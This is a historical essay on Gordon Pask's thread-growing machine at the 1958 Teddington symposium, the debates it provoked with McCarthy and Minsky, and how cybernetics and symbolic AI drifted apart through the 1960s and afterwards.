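Pask was the only one of the three to demonstrate a device, which grew threads in front of the audience. Minsky's geometry program was a hand-worked example, and the advice taker was a proposal. Other programs were further along. The Logic Theory Machine had proved theorems, and Samuel's checkers program had learned from play. Herbert Gelernter was also developing a geometry program at IBM.

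McCarthy's argument was easier to check than Pask's claims, even though Pask had a working device. Bar-Hillel could go through the argument line by line, and he counted 24 steps, made up of sixteen premises and eight deductions. Anyone with a copy of the proceedings can still do the same and find the trouble with the car. An observer could not tell from watching Pask's threads grow whether reward had taught them anything.

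### The discussion after Pask's paper

The printed discussion of Pask's paper fills about six pages. Besides MacKay's practical objections, it includes an exchange about machine learning. A participant named Kitz doubted that digital computers could learn. McCarthy, replying to Kitz rather than to Pask, said that one has to build specific learning mechanisms into them. Minsky does not appear in the discussion.

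McCarthy's answer accepts part of what Kitz had said. A computer does not learn just because it is a computer, and most programs in 1958 did the same thing on the hundredth run as on the first. Samuel's program learned because Samuel had written procedures for adjusting weights and storing positions. In his reply to Bar-Hillel, McCarthy went further, arguing that anyone who programs a computer to learn builds a sort of epistemology into it, meaning assumptions about what there is to know and how it comes to be known.

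The same is partly true of Pask's apparatus. He had not written a learning procedure, but he had chosen the solution and the electrodes, and he decided when to supply more current. Without these choices nothing would have adapted. He and McCarthy differed over how much such choices determined in advance. Samuel's program could change the weight of a feature but could not acquire a sense organ, and Pask maintained that his threads could acquire one.

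Selfridge praised Pask's experiments, which is less surprising because he did not think of himself as a symbolic programmer. Decades later, in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, he recalled meeting Newell in about 1954 and described the symbolic AI that Newell took up as different from his own group's work. He was speaking in hindsight and the label came later, but his account agrees with what he said about logic in 1958.

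Selfridge's own paper nevertheless gives a reason for caution about Pask's threads. *Pandemonium* (1959) recommdds many nearly independent modules working in parallel, partly because such an assembly is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact immediately and in complex ways. Pask's threads worked in parallel, but they shared one solution and competed for current, so a change to one could affect all the others. They would have been hard to improve by Selfridge's standard, so he could consistently admire the experiments and still build something else.

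Pask used the discussion to separate two things that people call reward. One kind changes probabilities. Suppose a program has three possible actions and chooses each a third of the time. When an action succeeds, the program raises its probability p by a fixed fraction a of the distance to certainty:

new p = p + a(1 − p)

It scales the other probabilities down so the total remains 1. With a = 0.2, one success raises the first action's probability from 0.33 to about 0.47 and lowers the others to about 0.27 each. The psychologists Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller used rules of this form in the 1950s to model learning in animals. The program still has the same three actions however long it trains.

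The other kind of reward lets the system grow. In Pask's machine, this reward was extra current, which let a new thread grow that might respond to something the old network had ignored. The current did not directly favour one response from a fixed list.

The distinction is real, but it separates two ways of using reward more clearly than it separates machines from programs. A programmer can write a program that creates new subroutines and gets more memory for them when it does well. McCarthy had listed the creation of subroutines as a requirement, and Pask accepted that drawing on a large enough stock of elements could stand in for growth. However many subroutines a computer adds, it still receives only the signals that its input devices deliver, whereas a thread is in contact with everything in the dish. Pask's case for building the machine in metal therefore rested largely on new senses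 such as the ear, and his evidence for them was weak.

| | Pask's threads | Minsky's heuristic programs | McCarthy's advice taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where structure comes from | Metal that builds up along the current and competes for it | Subgoals that the program sets up as it applies its methods | Sentences that people supply, and deductions from them |
| What the designer specifies | The solution, the electrodes, the current supply and the occasions for reward | The methods, the rules of thumb and the test for a solution | The formal language, the deduction routine and the first facts and heuristics |
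| What reward does | Provides current for more thread | In programs that learn, makes a successful method more likely to be tried again | Nothing in the early versions, which people improve by telling them things |

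## How the approaches separated after 1958 and how historians explain it

The split among the Teddington speakers was not immediate. In May 1959 Pask presented *The Natural History of Networks* in the United States, at a session that McCarthy chaired and Newell attended. But in October 1960 Minsky submitted a survey of AI in which he set self-organizing networks aside as a different subject. During the 1960s AI gained laboratories, departments and funding, in which researchers like Pask had little share.

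### From networks to conversation

Pask advised observers to study a network as a naturalist studies an animal, and wrote that when the network is a person, this means talking to them.

Newell asked how Pask's approach compared with his own. Newell's group wrote a program to model someone solving a logic problem, extending it step by step until it departed from what the person had done. They then rebuilt it and started again from the beginning. They had also tried sketching the whole behaviour first and adding detail later, but this had failed every time. Pask answered by pointing to the conversation they were having. Each had assumed that the other was a similar sort of being, and they could change their terms as they talked and still follow one another. Newell called this "a partial answer", which seems fair. Both men learned by following behaviour closely and revising their assumptions,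 but Newell's group ended up with a program that a stranger could run and test, while a successful trainer of networks had mainly acquired a skill.

In Pask's theory of training, if a network is trained well enough, an observer may become able to describe it in a single reference frame. Pask concluded that the trainer has then taught the network not to be a self-organizing system, and that it has become a learning machine of definite capacity. The operator of a chemical reactor might welcome that result. But if engineers can describe a machine this completely, they can probably build or program one like it directly, so the growing material is useful only until they know the design.

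In the paper, Pask reported that an adaptive teaching machine could replace the human trainer of a self-organizing system, though he gave no results. This hinted at his later work, which was mostly on teaching, with people as the learners. According to the Cybernetics Society, Bernard Scott was instrumental in developing two systems, CASTE and Thoughtsticker, at Pask's company in the 1970s. Pask explained the ideas behind this work in *Conversation Theory* (1976) and two related books.

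In conversation theory, learners understand a topic if they can explain both the topic and how they arrived at the explanation. Pask represented a subject as an "entailment mesh", a network of topics that people can derive from one another. Speed, distance and time form a very small mesh, because any two give the third. A student can start with whichever two make the most sense and derive the other. The teaching system must track what the student has explained and which topics the student can derive next. SAKI had measured only whether the trainee pressed the right key and how long it took.

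Pask still engaged with AI in these years, and in 1975 he contributed an essay on machine intelligence to *Soft Architecture Machines*, a book by the MIT architect Nicholas Negroponte. He treated intelligence as a property that an observer ascribes to a conversation when the participants show understanding. This continued his 1958 argument about how people come to attribute concepts to a machine. On this view, proving theorems was not enough to make a program intelligent.

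Teddington doesn't fit well as the turning point in Pask's career, because he was building teaching machines before the symposium and went on working with threads after it. Scott's review treats the early work as leading to conversation theory, which suggests that Pask's emphasis changed gradually.

### Minsky's case against networks

The clearest contemporary evidence of a separation is Minsky's survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), which he finished in 1960. Minsky left out theories of self-organizing neural networks, citing lack of space, but added that the omission was not too serious because the two areas had such different aims. Network researchers wanted to see how far a system could get with little built in at the start, while AI researchers wanted to use everything they knew to build the most powerful systems they could. Minsky expected that in problem-solving the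 networks "will never threaten to compete", although studying them might yield useful components.

Minsky's main technical argument concerned what he called credit assignment. A chess program may make a million internal decisions in a game that ends in a single win, loss or draw. If it gives each decision a millionth of the credit for a win, it rewards bad decisions as much as good ones. Equal shares can work in a network whose connections contribute almost independently, but Minsky thought such a network would be weak at solving problems. He had the impression that many people working on self-organizing systems did not feel the urgency of the credit-assignment problem.

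Minsky's example of failure was a program by Richard Friedberg that was meant to learn to write other programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions and ran them on a simulated computer. When one succeeded, its instructions became more likely to appear again in the same positions. The machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. After several improvements it was only a little worse than chance. Friedberg and his colleagues did better when they divided a problem into parts and solved them in order, without using reward.

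Pask's threads had the same problem. By his account, extra current lets whatever mechanisms are active at the time develop further. That may be enough when one region responds to one sound, but in a task with many steps, the current would also feed parts that had contributed nothing or had nearly caused a failure.

Minsky was dismissive of Ashby too. He thought "ultrastability", Ashby's name for the homeostat's ability to find a new stable arrangement, amounted to little more than searching until something stops the search. He cited Pask's Teddington paper but evidently treated it as philosophy. He listed it among works on the relation between mind and brain, next to the psychologist Kenneth Craik and the economist Friedrich Hayek, and did not discuss the threads.

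Minsky and Pask were closer on some questions than the survey's verdict on networks suggests. Minsky argued that a learning machine needs a graded sequence of problems, each within reach of the methods it learned on the last. Pask had built SAKI to give human trainees a very similar sequence. Minsky also rejected, for reasons Pask would probably have accepted, Samuel's view that a computer cannot think because it does only what people tell it to do. He replied that a programmer may set up an evolutionary system without understanding its limits, and cannot take all the credit if it produces structures that nobody anticipated.

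Minsky's career also makes a clean division hard to defend. In 1951 he and Dean Edmonds built a machine with about forty artificial synapses that learned by reward, and his 1954 thesis was on neural nets. In a 1988 review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy recalled that he and Minsky had expressed their ideas as proposals for programs by 1956, though their earlier work had not assumed programmable computers. Minsky told him that he had been influenced by McCulloch and Pitts but not by Wiener. McCulloch was as central to cybernetics as anyone except Wiener, so Minsky was still building on the field even though he rejected part of it. Much later, according to Patrick Winston's introduction to Minsky (1991), he wanted systems with both connectionist parts (neural networks) and symbolic ones.

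### What *Perceptrons* proved

In 1969 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the kind of network that Rosenblatt had presented at Teddington. A simple perceptron has a set of features, each computed from part of a picture and equal to 1 or 0. The perceptron multiplies each feature by a weight, which training can change, then adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold.

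Suppose the picture has only two points and the perceptron should answer yes when exactly one of them is black. If each feature looks at one point, the weights w₁ and w₂ have to satisfy these conditions:

- One black point must give yes, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t.
- No black points must give no, so 0 ≤ t.
- Two black points must give no, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The first condition makes w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t, and since t is not negative, 2t is at least t. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training will find suitable weights. A feature that depends on both points would solve the problem. But Minsky and Papert proved that to tell whether a picture of n points has an odd number of black ones, at least one feature must depend on all n. They also proved that features limited to any fixed number of points cannot determine, for pictures of every size, whether a figure is in one piece.

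The proofs cover networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not help much, but they did not prove it.

The Open University's *Conclusion*, from a course unit on symbolic AI and cybernetics, credits the book with having "killed most research into neural computing for fifteen years". It also quotes Papert's later admission that there was some hostility behind the research and that "Money was at stake." Competition for funds and personal animosity were therefore real, but they cannot have begun the separation in 1969, because Minsky had made much of the book's case in a 1961 survey. There he predicted that randomly connected perceptrons would probably never recognize the class of figures with two separate parts. The book's theorems also did not apply directly to Pask's threads, which were not perceptrons.

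Citation counts show the same shift over a longer period. *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, reports an analysis by Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières. In their analysis, connectionist work was more prominent through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but researchers cited it much less often than symbolic work in the 1970s and 1980s. These counts can date the decline, but they cannot show how much of it *Perceptrons* caused.

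### Money and departments

At first, the two sides shared some funders. The US Office of Naval Research paid for Pask's work at the University of Illinois while he was writing his 1959 paper. His host there was the physicist Heinz von Foerster, who had founded the Biological Computer Laboratory in 1958. The same office helped support the MIT electronics laboratory where Minsky did part of the work behind his survey, so a shortage of money on one side can hardly explain what he wrote in 1960.

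The balance changed when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense, began funding computer science. In his review, McCarthy gives much of the credit to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Around 1960, Licklider told the Air Force's scientific advisers that the military was building large command and control systems without supporting the relevant basic science. ARPA offered to create an office and a budget for such research if he would run it. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, dates the office to 1962 and compares the money to a flood. The Dartmouth study, by comparison, had run on $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation. Skinner thinks the freedom ARPA gave its researchers mattered as much as the amount.

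McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed the approval of committees of physicists, psychologists and electrical engineers. He made this point in a book review, in response to a chapter by the sociologist James Fleck that explained the rise of AI through its institutions and government support. McCarthy corrected several of Fleck's claims about America, including one about a 1952 conference that never took place. But he accepted that the American pioneers had met early, formed lasting research groups and become the authorities in their field. He denied only that the wider scientific establishment had done much to help them.

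The dates support this kind of explanation for the 1960s. According to Communications of the ACM, McCarthy and Minsky started what became MIT's AI laboratory in 1958, and by 1962 McCarthy had moved to Stanford to begin another project. Newell and Simon helped found the computer science department at what is now Carnegie Mellon University in 1965. All four were among the first eleven people to receive the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. Their students could find posts in the new departments, and students elsewhere could learn the subject from *Computers and Thought* (1963), a collection with a bibliography by Minsky. The column dates the firm boundaries against cybernetics to the same decade.

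Newell later recalled that researchers working on what he called continuous systems, the rival approach to AI, ended up in electrical engineering, while AI researchers went to computer science. Von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois was part of electrical engineering, but in 1960 Minsky was in MIT's mathematics department and its electronics laboratory. The separation into departments therefore reinforced a split that had already begun.

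Von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois closed in the mid-1970s. It had relied on military contracts, and in 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military research money to projects with a direct military purpose. The amendment also hurt AI, and Skinner treats it as part of a funding crisis in that field. But AI had several large laboratories and a place in computer science teaching, while the Illinois group depended much more on von Foerster and his contracts.

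### Ideas and personalities before 1958

Other writers trace the split to earlier differences in what the two sides believed. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, date two opposed visions of the computer to the early 1950s, when a few people realized that it could do more than calculate. Their contrast between minds and brains fits the Logic Theory Machine and the perceptron quite well, but Pask less well, because his threads were not a model of the brain and he did not start from the computer.

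Mitchell's *Symbols versus Cybernetics* gives Dartmouth a larger role. In her view, the 1956 meeting distinguished AI from several related efforts and defined its main areas of work, and Minsky's survey reported on the field four years later. This explains where AI got its name and agenda, but cyberneticians were not yet excluded, since the Dartmouth proposal included networks of nerve cells and Ashby took part. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) uses unpublished archives and describes the relationships among these fields in the 1950s as complex, which fits better with the mixed programme at Teddington.

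The philosopher Margaret Boden places the split in the 1960s and explains it mainly by what researchers wanted to study. Broadly, those interested in life stayed with cybernetics, and those interested in mind turned to symbolic computing. Pask is hard to place in her account too, because his growing machine belongs with the study of life but his paper about it was on concepts.

*The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), Andrew Pickering's history of the British cyberneticians, gives Pask more space. Pickering argues that the cyberneticians cared about what a system does as it interacts with a world it cannot fully know, whereas symbolic AI depends on representing that world. This matches what Pask wrote about observers in 1958, before ARPA had funded any AI. Pickering adds that the cyberneticians often worked outside universities, as Pask did at his private company, and had no regular way to train successors.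 This helps to explain why so few people carried on Pask's work.

The best-known evidence for a personal motive comes from McCarthy (1988), who wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with "cybernetics". He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a "guru" or to argue with him. If he remembered correctly, he was already distancing himself from cybernetics three years before Teddington.

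He was writing more than thirty years after the event, though, and he had given another reason the year before. McCarthy (1987) recalled that many of the papers he and Shannon received for *Automata Studies* had seemed pedestrian. Shannon had wanted a modest title for that book, so for the summer study McCarthy chose a name that would "nail the flag to the mast". The two reasons are compatible, since he gave Wiener as only one of several reasons. The statement about cybernetics is evidence of how McCarthy saw his choice in 1988, but it doesn't show that the other founders shared his motive or that he wanted nothing to do with cyberneticians. He included Ashby in *Automata Studies* and chaired Pask's session in 1959.

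In the same review, McCarthy made a more useful distinction, between programming computers and building machines. He said Dartmouth was where people first publicly stressed programming as the key to AI. Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had not thought in those terms. Turing had, in 1950, but when McCarthy later asked a panel of pioneers whether they had read Turing's paper early on, none of them had. This difference existed before 1958, and it separates Pask from Minsky better than any contrast between brains and symbols does. Nobody had to choose a side yet, because a laboratory could still do both kinds of work.

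### Trained networks and the growing machine

Minsky's prediction that networks would never compete turned out to be wrong. A column in *Communications of the ACM* observes that AI now refers almost exclusively to neural networks trained on large collections of data, and calls this a profound break with earlier approaches. The change has also affected how the history is told. Newell could describe the history of AI as a series of choices in which symbols won, but Cardon, Cointet and Mazières titled their study *Neurons Spike Back*, and the online history *Intelligence is not Artificial* suggests that neural networks might fit better under cybernetics.

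Papert mocked an earlier version of this story in the 1980s, when networks were first returning to favour. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, he told it as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics, one of them natural, with features inherited from the study of the brain. The family tree is reasonable in tracing today's networks to the model nerve cells of McCulloch and Pitts, but Pask's threads do not belong on the same branch.

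Training a modern network has more in common with a method that Minsky described in 1961 under the name of hill-climbing. The method treats performance as a quantity E that depends on many adjustable numbers. For each number w, it estimates how E would change if w changed slightly, and then takes a small step in the direction of improvement:

new w = w + s × ∂E/∂w

where s sets the size of the step. Minsky saw the attraction, which was that the work of finding the direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. He doubted that the method would solve hard problems, because a small change usually made either no difference or a very large one, and the search would wander about on the flat parts.

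Researchers later avoided much of this trouble by using units that respond smoothly, so that small changes in the weights produce small changes in the output. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, works backwards from the error at the output, through many layers if necessary, and calculates a separate correction for every weight. This largely solves the credit-assignment problem inside a network, whereas Pask's method supplied extra current without directing it to the threads that had helped produce the result.

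The physical difference is just as large. In an ordinary trained network, the designers decide the number of weights and how the layers connect. Training changes only the values of the weights, not the chips that store them. A network trained on photographs cannot detect floor vibrations unless somebody attaches a sensor, whereas Pask wanted the material to grow its own sensors.

Because the weights are numbers, anyone who has them can copy the network exactly and test the copies under different conditions. Pask could not do that with a dish of threads. Researchers who study trained networks still share one of his problems, because they can read every weight and be unable to predict what the network will do. Like his naturalist, they often find out by interacting with it, but they can also restore it to its earlier state and try again.
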